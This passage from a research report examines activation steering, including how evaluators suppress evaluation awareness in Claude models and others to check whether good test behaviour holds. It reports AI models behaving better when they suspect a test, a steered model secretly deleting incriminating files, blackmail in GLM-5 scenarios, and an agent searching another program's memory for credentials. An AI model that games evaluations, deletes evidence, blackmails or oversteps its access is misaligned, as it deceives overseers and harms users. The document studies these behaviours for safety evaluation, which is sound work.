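| Plain erasure | 1.5 | 49.8 | 46.6 | 27.6 | 36.5 | 26.2 |

The MidSteer switch removed the horses completely, since ordinary motorcycle pictures score 51.8 for "horse". It changed the images of all four other subjects more than one LEACE setting did and less than the other. A straight line between those two settings gives an average change of about 22.5 at the switch's horse score, compared with about 21 for the switch itself. The same calculation for the plain methods gives about 32 for erasure and 29 for reflection, although reflection also turned motorcycles into horses.

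Replacement therefore has a small advantage here, but it was measured on only one concept, without margins of error, and may not hold for language models. FID also measures only how much the images change, and an image could change a lot and be just as good.

For language models, the paper measures the effects of erasure and switching differently, so its charts don't show which does less damage for the same effect. The erasure results show that two ways of pushing away can differ greatly in how much they affect other subjects. A judge model scored from 0 to 10 how much of the requested subject each text contained. Plain erasure at strength 5 and LEACE at strength 3 both lowered the horse score in Qwen2.5-7B from 8.7 to 0.6. The average score for motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators fell from 8.5 to 0.7 with plain erasure, but only to 8.4 with LEACE. If a researcher compared a counterpart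 method with plain erasure alone, the counterpart method could easily do better for reasons unrelated to having a counterpart.

The model matters too. In Llama 2 7B, LEACE at strength 3 lowered the horse score to 0.2 but cut the average for the other subjects to 4.0. At strength 1, which in theory erases the concept exactly, both models kept writing about horses almost as much as before. To stop them, the researchers had to push the horse component to the opposite side of the mean, at twice its original distance.

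They also switched toxicity to helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat, testing three methods that each use both concepts. At strength 5, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, while plain reflection raised it to 0.380. The average score on four unrelated concepts stayed at about 8.5 with MidSteer and LEACE-Switch but fell to 3.1 with reflection. MidSteer reduced toxicity without raising the helpfulness score, which stayed at 0.117.

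How much knowledge the model lost in this experiment is unknown, because the researchers used MMLU questions to measure how similar the steered answers were to the unsteered ones (0.94 out of 1 for MidSteer), not how many were correct.

### Other direct comparisons

The September 2026 grader experiment also used both kinds of reference in one model, but it matched the vectors by length rather than by effect, and it examined behaviour, not capability.

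The white-box section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't compare the costs of the two methods, although Anthropic can edit the activations of its own frontier models. The researchers read activations but didn't change any. They gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, which puts activations into words, and had it look for differences between what the model represented and what it wrote. They applied this mostly to transcripts that their monitoring had flagged from an early snapshot.

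| Comparison | Same concept, model and layers | Equal effect | Same capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues: deletion or replacement | Yes | No | No, answers only |
| Gaintseva and colleagues: erasing or switching horses in SDXL | Yes | Nearly | Same tests, but of changes in other images |
| Grader experiment: neutral or paired reference | Yes | No, equal length | No, behaviour only |

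### A fixed push or a target position

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three ways of moving a model toward a desired trait. All three steer toward the same end of a pair, so the paper doesn't test pushing away from a concept against moving toward its counterpart. It is still relevant because it shows how much the loss of usefulness depends on which tokens' activations a method changes and how far it moves them.

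The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts and then tried to undo their effect by steering. In the honesty scenarios, the model had made a serious mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in the closing instruction, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. In the compassion scenarios, the prompt told the model to dismiss a distressed user.

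A linear classifier trained on 50 scenarios supplied both the steering direction and a boundary m between the two kinds of answer. If ρ is a token's position along the direction, the three methods are:

- **Fixed push:** add αv to every token, where v is as long as the gap between the two groups' average positions.
- **Target position:** if ρ is below m, move the token to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the positions of good answers.
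- **Mirror:** if ρ is below m, move the token up by 2α(m − ρ), which reflects it across the boundary when α is 1.

For each method, the researchers chose the setting that produced the strongest trait while keeping at least 90 percent of normal coherence. They therefore limited one kind of damage, the loss of coherence, and let the strength of the trait vary. The table shows the results for Llama, with trait and coherence scored from 0 to 100. The unsteered model scored 82.2 percent on MMLU.

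| Trait | Method | Trait score | Coherence | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | |
| | Fixed push | 75 | 89 | about −13 |
| | Target position | 77 | 87 | about −16 |
| | Mirror | 62 | 89 | −3.3 |
| Compassion | Malicious prompt, no steering | 25 | 88 | |
| | Fixed push | 78 | 87 | about −7 |
| | Target position | 75 | 91 | −3.9 |
| | Mirror | 71 | 95 | −0.1 |

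The fixed push was the most damaging method overall. At higher strengths, MMLU accuracy under compassion steering fell below the 25 percent expected from guessing. But in honesty steering at the chosen settings, the two methods produced about the same honesty, and the target method lowered MMLU accuracy slightly more than the fixed push did.

The paper traces this loss to neutral text. In Llama, tokens from ordinary exam questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the target method classified them as dishonest and moved them all the way to the target. If the boundary is at 0 and the target at 5.6, a neutral token at −0.1 moves by 5.7. The mirror method, even at its chosen α of 4, moves the same token by only 0.8. In Qwen, the target method for honesty changed MMLU by at most about 0.6 points, so target positions don't always cause a large loss.

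In Llama, the mirror method appears to do the least damage to the model's usefulness, but it also restored the least honesty. For compassion, the methods with larger effects also did more damage, so they might just be at different points on one trade-off curve. The Qwen results make that less likely, because the fixed push restored less compassion than the other two methods (71 compared with 77 and 78) and still lowered MMLU scores more.

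Results for a third trait, non-toxicity, are similar. In Llama, the fixed push reached a non-toxicity score of 85 and the target method 83. In a separate comparison with the unsteered model's answers, where a 50 percent win rate means no loss, the fixed push at that strength won only 6 percent of the time, while the target method won at least 44 percent at every strength tested. However, the researchers measured toxicity at layer 26 and these win rates at layer 29, so even this comparison fails one condition of a fair test.

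The honesty vector also worked on tasks it wasn't built for. It raised Llama's score on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs, from 53.6 percent to 77.1 with the fixed push, 81.2 with the target method and 75.5 with the mirror method. The target method also raised the MASK score from 46.2 to 79.4 percent in a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. In AuditBench, where an investigator looks for behaviours that a model was trained to hide, the target and mirror methods raised the discovery rate from a little over 40 percent to between 83 and 91 percent.

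The researchers also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which they must deceive their crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target method and to 80 percent with the mirror method. The researchers attribute this to honesty because, they say, these methods cause no measurable loss of capability. That seems inconsistent with a 16-point loss on MMLU for the same trait in the same model. Under the target method, the impostors may have lost some of the extra games because they played worse, so the mirror result is better evidence of honesty.

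### Why a target position is not a counterpart

A target position sets where an activation should end up along one direction, and a counterpart determines which direction that is. An operator can choose either without the other, as shown by the earlier example with h = (5, 1, 3), where the first number stands for "test" and the second for "real".

| | Neutral reference | "Real" as the reference |
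|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 3) |
| Target position | (1, 1, 3) | (1.3, 3.5, 3) |

Setting "test" to its neutral value uses a target position but no counterpart, since the "real" number stays at 1. Adding the paired difference uses a counterpart without setting a target position. The honesty study's direction always runs from dishonest to honest, so it compares the two rows within the right-hand column. Testing whether a counterpart preserves capability requires comparing the columns.

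A target position also doesn't have to be a normal state. For honesty in Llama, the chosen target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. The standard deviation was measured on averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens, but the target is still well outside the range of the honest answers used to build the vector. The extra distance may partly explain why the method reduced the model's usefulness so much when it moved neutral text.

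### The case for each kind

Pushing away works for any concept a researcher can locate, including ones with no opposite, such as "weddings". It also makes experiments easier to interpret, because lowering a model's "test" component to the neutral level doesn't introduce a new cause for any change in behaviour. Steering the model toward "real" might make it more careful because it now represents a person who could get hurt, rather than because it no longer represents a test. In the grader experiment, for instance, the added state seemed to cause the bad behaviour.

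This advantage holds only if the push stops near neutral. Gaintseva and colleagues had to push far past neutral before their models stopped writing about horses. At that point the edit adds a strong negative "horse" component, and nobody knows what that component represents in the model.

The argument for steering toward a counterpart is that a model has to assume something in order to continue. An agent working on a customer's database must decide whether the records matter, and "not a test" doesn't settle that question. A counterpart gives it a definite situation, and the operator can check whether its actions fit. Gong and colleagues' concept replacements support this to a degree, because their models more often settled on an answer that fitted a known concept when the edit supplied one. The SDXL figures suggest that adding a counterpart doesn't have to disturb unrelated material more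 than erasure does.

But the supplied belief may be false, and a model that acts on it can fail in new ways. Suppose steering convinces an agent in a simulated office that the office is real. The agent might stop to ask a nonexistent manager for approval, or refuse to delete files it would have deleted if it thought it was in a test. It would complete fewer tasks, although it had lost no knowledge or skill. Counting only finished tasks would make this look like damage from steering, even though the model behaved sensibly given what the operator had made it believe.

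## What has steering shown in safety evaluations?

Safety evaluators use steering to change how a model represents its own situation, even if the new representation is false. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so evaluators suppress that recognition, run the test again and compare the results. If the model behaves worse, its original score may have been too favourable.

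For example, Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the model's low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025). Much of the evidence on this question comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how the company tested each model.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one of its tests of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model the chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. The model never did, but more than 80 percent of its answers mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. That leaves fewer than 20 answers in which it might have believed the scenario was real, so the perfect score is weak evidence about how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. If its true failure rate in such cases were 14 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing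 no failures in 20 answers.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers steered the model away from 14 directions at every token. Ten were SAE features. Four of these, including "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The researchers found the other six less systematically, for instance by checking which features were active when the model mentioned a test. The last four directions came from contrastive pairs: fictional versus real, hypothetical versus current, testing versus conversation, and testing versus no statement.

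In this experiment, the SAE features and the last pair steer the model away from a concept, while the other three pairs steer it toward a counterpart, such as a real scenario.

The researchers chose steering strengths by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously damage the writing. They excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled. The table shows results on three tests, with Sonnet 4, the previous model, for comparison.

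| Test | Answers that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most produced misaligned actions in at most 5 percent of cases, and some produced none. Ten random SAE features, applied at the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. The 8 or 9 percent figure comes from the most effective of the 14 directions, so it probably overstates that direction's true effect somewhat.

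Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model has also improved in other ways. The research sabotage results support the claim of improvement well, because even steered Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4. The honeypot results support it only weakly, since 9 percent and 11 percent are hard to tell apart with 100 prompts. In the financial crimes test, the model rarely mentioned being tested and still behaved well. Steering affected an earlier training snapshot more, sometimes making it behave worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

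In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company where it had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and it learned that a compliance scan might expose this. A maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a log. Without steering, it emphatically refused to delete them and said it would be open about the situation. When steered from "testing" toward "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

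The unsteered answer hadn't mentioned a test, so recognition may influence the model even when it doesn't put it into words. Another experiment in the card points the same way without editing any activations. For each possible next token, the researchers exaggerated the difference between the scores from Sonnet 4.5 and those from Sonnet 4:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

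With α at 1, a token that scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one scores 5 in the amplified model. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned them. The tendency was apparently already present in Sonnet 4.5 but too weak to show in its text.

The researchers also steered the model in 50 longer audits, in which another model plays an investigator and sets up situations over many turns. They had to steer less strongly because the model broke down more easily. Several directions increased concerning behaviour, mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. The model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. The directions that worsened several behaviours at once included the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which has no counterpart, and the "fictional or real" pair.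 These results can't show which kind works better, because the researchers set the SAE features, but not the pair vectors, to a standard length.

These evaluations did not test the model's knowledge or reasoning under steering. The filter for garbled text would catch a model whose output had become incoherent, but not one that had become slightly worse at thinking through consequences.

To test whether the same features matter without steering, the researchers sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier snapshot. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned actions a little better than chance. Test recognition, as these features measure it, therefore accounts for only a small part of the variation in unsteered behaviour.

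### Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reused the general method and tests from its *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, but this time derived every steering vector from contrastive prompts. Two vectors were averages over a range of system prompts that describe evaluation or ordinary use, and the other two came from the "testing or conversation" and "fictional or real" pairs. The controls were pairs with similar grammar but no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

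The researchers steered at all layers, with a strength corresponding to a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the network. The total effect is larger than that figure suggests because the additions accumulate from layer to layer. They found that this was about the strongest setting that kept odd outputs negligible.

Only the "testing or conversation" vector had a sizeable effect in the audits. Steered with it, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but better than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, with smaller ones in self-preservation and unprompted deception. Misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and help with deceiving users.

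Anthropic did check capability in this case, but to find out whether the model was sandbagging, meaning that it deliberately did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge. The researchers steered it on two parts of LAB-Bench, a multiple-choice test of practical biology, and its accuracy didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about steering's effect on usefulness, but the earlier studies found that a model can keep its exam scores while its writing or multi-step work gets worse.

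The steering did not fully remove the awareness it targeted. The researchers used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness and clearly reduced unspoken awareness, but the oracle still found signs of unspoken awareness in many transcripts. This test is lenient, however, because one positive token out of 50 was enough to flag a transcript. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness on 2 percent of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64 percent of transcripts that contained no awareness.

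### Mythos Preview and later models

Before steering Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured how often the model recognised a test. The researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation, then examined the model's activations at the start of each of its turns. They found some form of awareness in 7.6 percent of audit turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. In 465 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding work with the model, the figure was about 0.3 percent, or seven of roughly 2,700 turns. Awareness was especially common in audits about shutdown, high-stakes autonomy and the discovery of wrongdoing, but the researchers saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in those scenarios.

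Two ways of detecting evaluation awareness, a vector from contrastive prompts and written descriptions of the activations, agreed only weakly. If the vector is a noisy detector, steering against a similar one may miss part of the awareness and disturb other things as well. When Anthropic steered against evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour reportedly got slightly worse.

Opus 4.7 may be more worrying. Suppressing its evaluation awareness reportedly raised deception more than it did in earlier models. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight than the results above. If it is right, the type of behaviour matters, because a model that helps with misuse may have failed to notice the user's bad intentions, but that is a poor explanation for deception that nobody asked for.

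Evidence for more recent models is more limited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, finds no new concerning alignment properties, but this is an overall judgement, not a measurement of what steering changed. The white-box section of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relied on reading activations without editing them.

### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows how Claude would have acted if it had believed these scenarios were real, so nobody can check whether steering revealed that behavior. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment, so they knew its deployment behavior in advance.

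The researchers first trained the model on documents that described this habit and stated that a particular cue always signals an evaluation. They then had it write code and trained it further on answers that followed the pattern. The trained model used type hints more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering made it act as if it were deployed again, even when the cue was present. The researchers had built the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training. That matters because a real evaluator has to choose a vector without knowing what behaviour the model is hiding.

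The experiment shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour in at least one case, but it can fail in others. In the model organism that Donnelly and colleagues trained, steering toward deployment still left the test marker on more than 90 percent of exam answers. Type hints are also unrelated to recognising harm, so if a vector weakened both a model's recognition of tests and its ability to notice misuse, the coding experiment would detect only the first effect.

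### Tests of ability and tests of refusal

A model's written reasoning may describe a request as a test of how well the model follows instructions, or as a test of whether it will refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that behaviour differed greatly between the two cases. They sampled 500 answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they made the model mention tests especially often. Another model sorted the answers by how their written reasoning described being tested.

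| What the reasoning mentions | Share of answers (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1 | 34.7 |
| A test of ability | 10.4 | 42.6 |
| A test of safety | 10.9 | 79.8 |
| Both | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| A test of unspecified kind | 4.0 | 77.2 |

The model refused 44.7 percent of the time overall, ten points more than when it mentioned no test. This may be partly because the most blatantly harmful requests also look the most like tests. But when each request counts equally, the model still refused much more often when it mentioned a safety test (73.6 percent) than when it mentioned no test (38.8 percent).

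Zhuang and Aranguri then steered with the average of 16 vectors from Hua and colleagues. The next table includes only the answers that still mentioned a test, and gives the kind of test they mentioned.

| Steering | Ability only (%) | Safety only (%) | Both (%) | Unspecified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 43.9 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Away from evaluation | 18.7 | 37.7 | 1.7 | 41.9 |
| Toward evaluation | 57.0 | 19.4 | 19.3 | 4.3 |

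Two experiments could therefore report the same drop in evaluation awareness but have removed different thoughts. Refusals might fall sharply if steering removed thoughts about safety tests, but hardly change if it mainly removed thoughts about ability tests. We can't tell from these percentages whether steering turned one kind of thought into another, because it also changed which answers mentioned a test. The row for steering away from evaluation is uncertain because this steering sometimes removed every mention of a test from the answers to a given request.

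A further experiment tested whether suspecting a test causes the model to refuse. For 52 of the requests, the researchers took an answer that didn't mention a test, replaced one sentence of its reasoning, and let the model finish 50 times. With the sentence "Wait, the user might be testing me", the model refused 58.7 percent of the time. It refused 48.8 percent of the time when the sentence was about a test of its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7 percent when it was about a test of its ability to refuse. The original answers were refusals in 42.3 percent of cases, so even the sentence about following instructions made the model refuse more often.

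Some of that difference probably comes from the wording, since a sentence about refusing can prompt the model to refuse. The suggestion that the user was testing the model's "boundaries", which names no action, gave 60.4 percent, about the same as the plain version. One sentence about ability, on whether the model could generate such content, raised refusals slightly instead of lowering them. A second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed similar trends, including that exception.

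Zhuang and Aranguri also tried the opposite edit, cutting off Qwen's answers just before they mentioned a test and letting it continue. Qwen wrote a similar thought again in about two thirds of the continuations, and in more than half of those it did so in the next sentence. Deleting the words doesn't remove whatever in the prompt led to them, which is one reason to edit activations instead.

### Calm models and destructive actions

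The system card for Mythos Preview describes another steering experiment, this one on destructive actions that an early version of the model sometimes took while coding, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Anthropic's researchers collected real cases from internal use, cut each transcript off just before the harmful step, and let the model continue under different kinds of steering.

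Some of the vectors represented emotions and came from stories, like those in the Gemma experiment described earlier. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or a perfectionist, cautious or analytical personality had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that the positive emotions push the model to act at once, while the negative ones make it stop and think, which makes the risks more salient.

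The pattern also appeared without steering. Transcripts that led to destructive actions showed more activity along the positive emotion vectors beforehand, and less along the negative and careful ones, than similar transcripts in which the model stopped to think. In Gemma, calm and confidence had mixed effects on cheating, so the effect of calm probably depends on the task and the model.

Even steering for a harmless aim, such as making an assistant calmer, can weaken safety behaviour, because a model's caution may depend on states that look unrelated to safety. Tests of the unsteered model reveal little about this risk, so an operator who plans to deploy a steered model needs to run the safety tests with the steering switched on.

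Researchers can't always predict a direction's effect from its name. In one transcript, an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a coding task and started searching another program's memory for them. Steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in either direction reduced this search. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the search. When they turned it up, the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and only a larger one led to refusal.

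### From "worse when steered" to "worse in deployment"

Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate m when it takes a situation for real and at a lower rate t when it takes it for a test. If it wrongly suspects a test in a share a of real situations, then

rate in deployment = (1 − a) · m + a · t

Steering is an attempt to measure m. The measurement is right only if steering removes the suspicion and changes nothing else that affects behaviour.

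If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the resulting error in an audit depends on how often it recognises one. In the Mythos Preview audits, 7.6 percent of turns showed signs of awareness. If the model behaved perfectly in those turns and misbehaved at a rate m in the rest, the audits would have measured 92.4 percent of m. With awareness in 0.3 percent of real turns, the deployment rate would be 99.7 percent of m. The audits would then have understated the deployment rate by about 7 percent, or 17 percent if the ambiguous turns count as well. This correction is small next to other uncertainties, though it would be larger for the scenarios about shutdown and autonomy, where awareness was more common. It could be many times larger for the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, where the model nearly always mentioned a test.

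Steering may also measure m badly. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic raises the possibility that asking "is this a test?" is part of how the model recognises misuse. A strange request with a suspiciously convenient justification looks like both a test and an attempt to manipulate the model. A steered model might then miss manipulation that an unsteered one would notice in real use, so the steered result would exaggerate the danger.

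Several findings fit this account. The increase in Opus 4.6 was largest for cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and almost absent in the tests of blackmail and sabotage. During training, the same model raised the possibility that it was in a test when asked to prove a false theorem or use an empty database. In those cases, identifying a possible test coincided with detecting that something was wrong. Zhuang and Aranguri also cite work by Aranguri and Bloom in which directions for suppressing evaluation awareness overlapped with directions for the user's intent.

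Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says this explanation shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to steer the model on real misuse attempts from deployment. If it normally refuses them but complies when steered, the vector has removed something that protects real users. The low rate of awareness in Anthropic's internal coding transcripts doesn't test the explanation, because employees doing ordinary work rarely try to misuse the model.

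Another possibility is that steering impairs the model. In the steered honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, whereas the unsteered model's misaligned answers usually include such reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. General damage can't be the full explanation, since steering with random features produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. In one audit, the steered model used data marked "do not use" after stating that this broke the rules, so the violation didn't come from misreading the policy.

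A narrower impairment, such as reduced deliberation, is harder to rule out. The emotion experiment suggests that deliberation protects against destructive actions, so a vector that only made a model deliberate less could cause misbehaviour without changing whether the model believed the scenario. A multiple-choice biology test wouldn't detect this. Vitenko's vector against checking probably had a similar effect in mathematics. Evaluators could test for the problem by measuring how much a model deliberates on harmless tasks under the same steering. Better controls would also help, since a replication that Zhuang and Aranguri cite found that unrelated vectors can suppress awareness as much as vectors made for that purpose.

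Moving toward the counterpart can also cause the change in behaviour. "Testing or conversation" was the only vector with a sizeable effect in the Opus 4.6 audits, and it moves the model toward a conversation with a user. The honeypots, however, have no user, only an automated message with instructions. The steered Sonnet 4.5 that deleted the files first said it would be happy to help, so it may have become more eager to please rather than less suspicious of a test. But eagerness can't be the whole explanation there, because steering with the feature for suspicious content, which has no such counterpart, also raised misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5.

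A model that behaves better because it recognises a test is not necessarily scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising the test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In that case, the deployed model could still behave worse than the tests suggest, but clearer instructions or further training might be enough to fix the problem.

A steered test measures how often a model misbehaves in the test's own scenarios, not in deployment as a whole. Honeypots combine a motive, an opportunity and a promise of secrecy, and ordinary users' requests seldom contain all three. If one request in 10,000 did, and the model misbehaved in 9 percent of those cases, it would misbehave about nine times in a million requests.

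## How can the effect of a concept be told from the effect of the disturbance?

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's steering experiments on GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download. The team found that steering with a vector about where someone puts a book changed the model's blackmail rate about as much as steering with a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. A change in behaviour under steering therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the concept the vector is named for caused it.

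### A vector about a bookshelf

The team used a scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests in which an AI agent has the chance to blackmail someone. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes three groups of vectors. The first contrasted evaluation with deployment, and one of its vectors, labelled "hua_et_al", apparently comes from the type-hint study, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. The second came from pairs unrelated to safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf". The third was meant to make the model treat a test as having a different purpose, such as measuring capability instead of safety. The team added each vector at all layers at once, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.6.

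The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but never when steered toward the top shelf, where it often stated that it was in an evaluation. The vectors' effects sometimes reversed as the strength increased. One vector could also make the model mention tests less often and behave better in the answers that didn't mention one; if the model were gaming evaluations, we would expect the opposite. Early results suggested that vectors about a test's purpose worked at least as well as vectors against awareness. Smith gives no blackmail rates, so it is unclear how closely the bookshelf vector matched the evaluation vector.

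The team also checked whether steering had badly damaged the model, using MATH, a set of competition math problems, and BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly. These tests can rule out a collapse in performance, but not the narrower loss of deliberation discussed earlier.

The opposite effects of the two shelves make general damage an unlikely explanation. If E(α) is the change in a behaviour at strength α, compared with no steering, it splits into two parts:

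part that ignores the sign = [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2

part that depends on the sign = [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2

A push that only disrupts the model should do about equal damage in either direction, so most general damage falls in the first part, the effect that both directions share. The bookshelf vector had a large second part, the effect that depends on direction. It changed something in GLM-5 that affected blackmail, although it isn't clear from the sentences what that was.

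The model's baseline rate of blackmail may explain some of this. On the S-shaped curve described earlier, a push that adds 1 to the log odds of blackmail raises a rate of 50 percent to 73 percent, but a rate of 2 percent only to 5 percent. A model with a baseline near 50 percent would therefore respond to many small influences, including an accidental one from a sentence about shelves. This also makes the Sonnet 4.5 result less reassuring. Ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions there, but unsteered Sonnet never misbehaved on those prompts either, so a small accidental push could easily have gone unnoticed.

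The replication undermines any claim that depends on a single unrelated vector having no effect. It also strengthens the earlier worry that an evaluation vector changes behaviour through some other mechanism. But it covers only one model in one scenario, and in Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6 only one vector had a sizeable effect. Smith says the team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, though it wants more work done before anyone relies on them.

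In the summary, Smith advises laboratories to rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline. That is sensible if the baseline is a single vector assumed to be harmless. But with many unrelated vectors, a researcher can see how large an effect steering with an unrelated vector usually has, and the bookshelf result is a reason to test more of them.

### What each control rules out

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If random vectors change the behaviour as much, the steering vector's meaning isn't needed to explain the result. A commenter added one random vector to the experiment on automated and human grading in *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*. The unsteered model scored 19 for power-seeking. The score rose to 24 with the random vector, 33 with the original vector, and 42 with the version that changed only the grader. The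 larger increases suggest that the concept matters, but a single random vector can't show how much the effects of random vectors vary.

The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a vector beats all but k of its N controls, the chance of a rank that high by luck is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

With ten controls, the p-value can't fall below 1/11, or about 9 percent, even if the vector beats them all. Reaching 5 percent takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 1 percent takes at least 99.

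Random directions are also a weak control. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B uses 5,120 numbers per token, which gives 0.014, so a random direction contains almost nothing of the concept or of anything related to it. Activations vary far more along some directions than others. A random direction mostly misses the ones with the most variation, so it may disturb the model less than a real steering vector of the same length.

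One remedy is to use PCA to find the few dimensions along which activations vary most, and draw random directions only from those. If the steering vector still does better than these random directions, its effect doesn't come simply from pushing along high-variance dimensions.

Shuffled labels keep even more of the original recipe. The researcher takes the same contrastive pairs, flips a coin for each to decide which text counts as positive, and averages the differences again:

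v_shuffled = (1/N) · Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

Shuffling the labels within pairs removes only their consistent order and keeps the texts, the topic and the method of building the vector. If the shuffled vectors work as well as the original, the labels contributed nothing. This control can't detect a confound that runs in the same order through every pair, such as the answer letter, because shuffling removes it together with the concept.

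Unrelated pairs, like the ones about the shelf, do preserve a consistent order. They test whether any coherent difference between two sentences would have had the same effect. Their weakness is that a person decides which pairs are unrelated, and the model may represent the sentences in ways that person didn't foresee.

### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match them by how far they shift the model's output on unrelated prompts. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

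KL = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

Here p is the unsteered model's probability for a token and q is the steered model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. For small pushes it grows with the square of the strength:

KL ≈ ½ · α² · F(v)

F(v) measures how sensitive the output is to direction v. Suppose that, at a strength of 1, one vector gives a divergence of 0.04 and another gives 0.16. To bring both to 0.10, the operator would set the first to a strength of about 1.6 and the second to about 0.8. If the vectors were matched by length instead, the second would have four times the divergence of the first.

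Luo and colleagues chose every strength this way, using only the neutral prompts, before looking at the target behaviour. This prevents a researcher from tuning the real vector for the best result while leaving the controls untuned. Raj had matched his controls in a similar way.

A difference-of-means vector for steering away from sycophancy was tested at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, along with 320 controls of each of three kinds. The vector raised the log odds of the intended answer by 4.23 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50 percent to almost 99 percent.

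| Control | Effect that 5% of controls exceed | Controls that beat the vector | Typical size of cosine with the vector | Controls with a cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight busiest dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25% |

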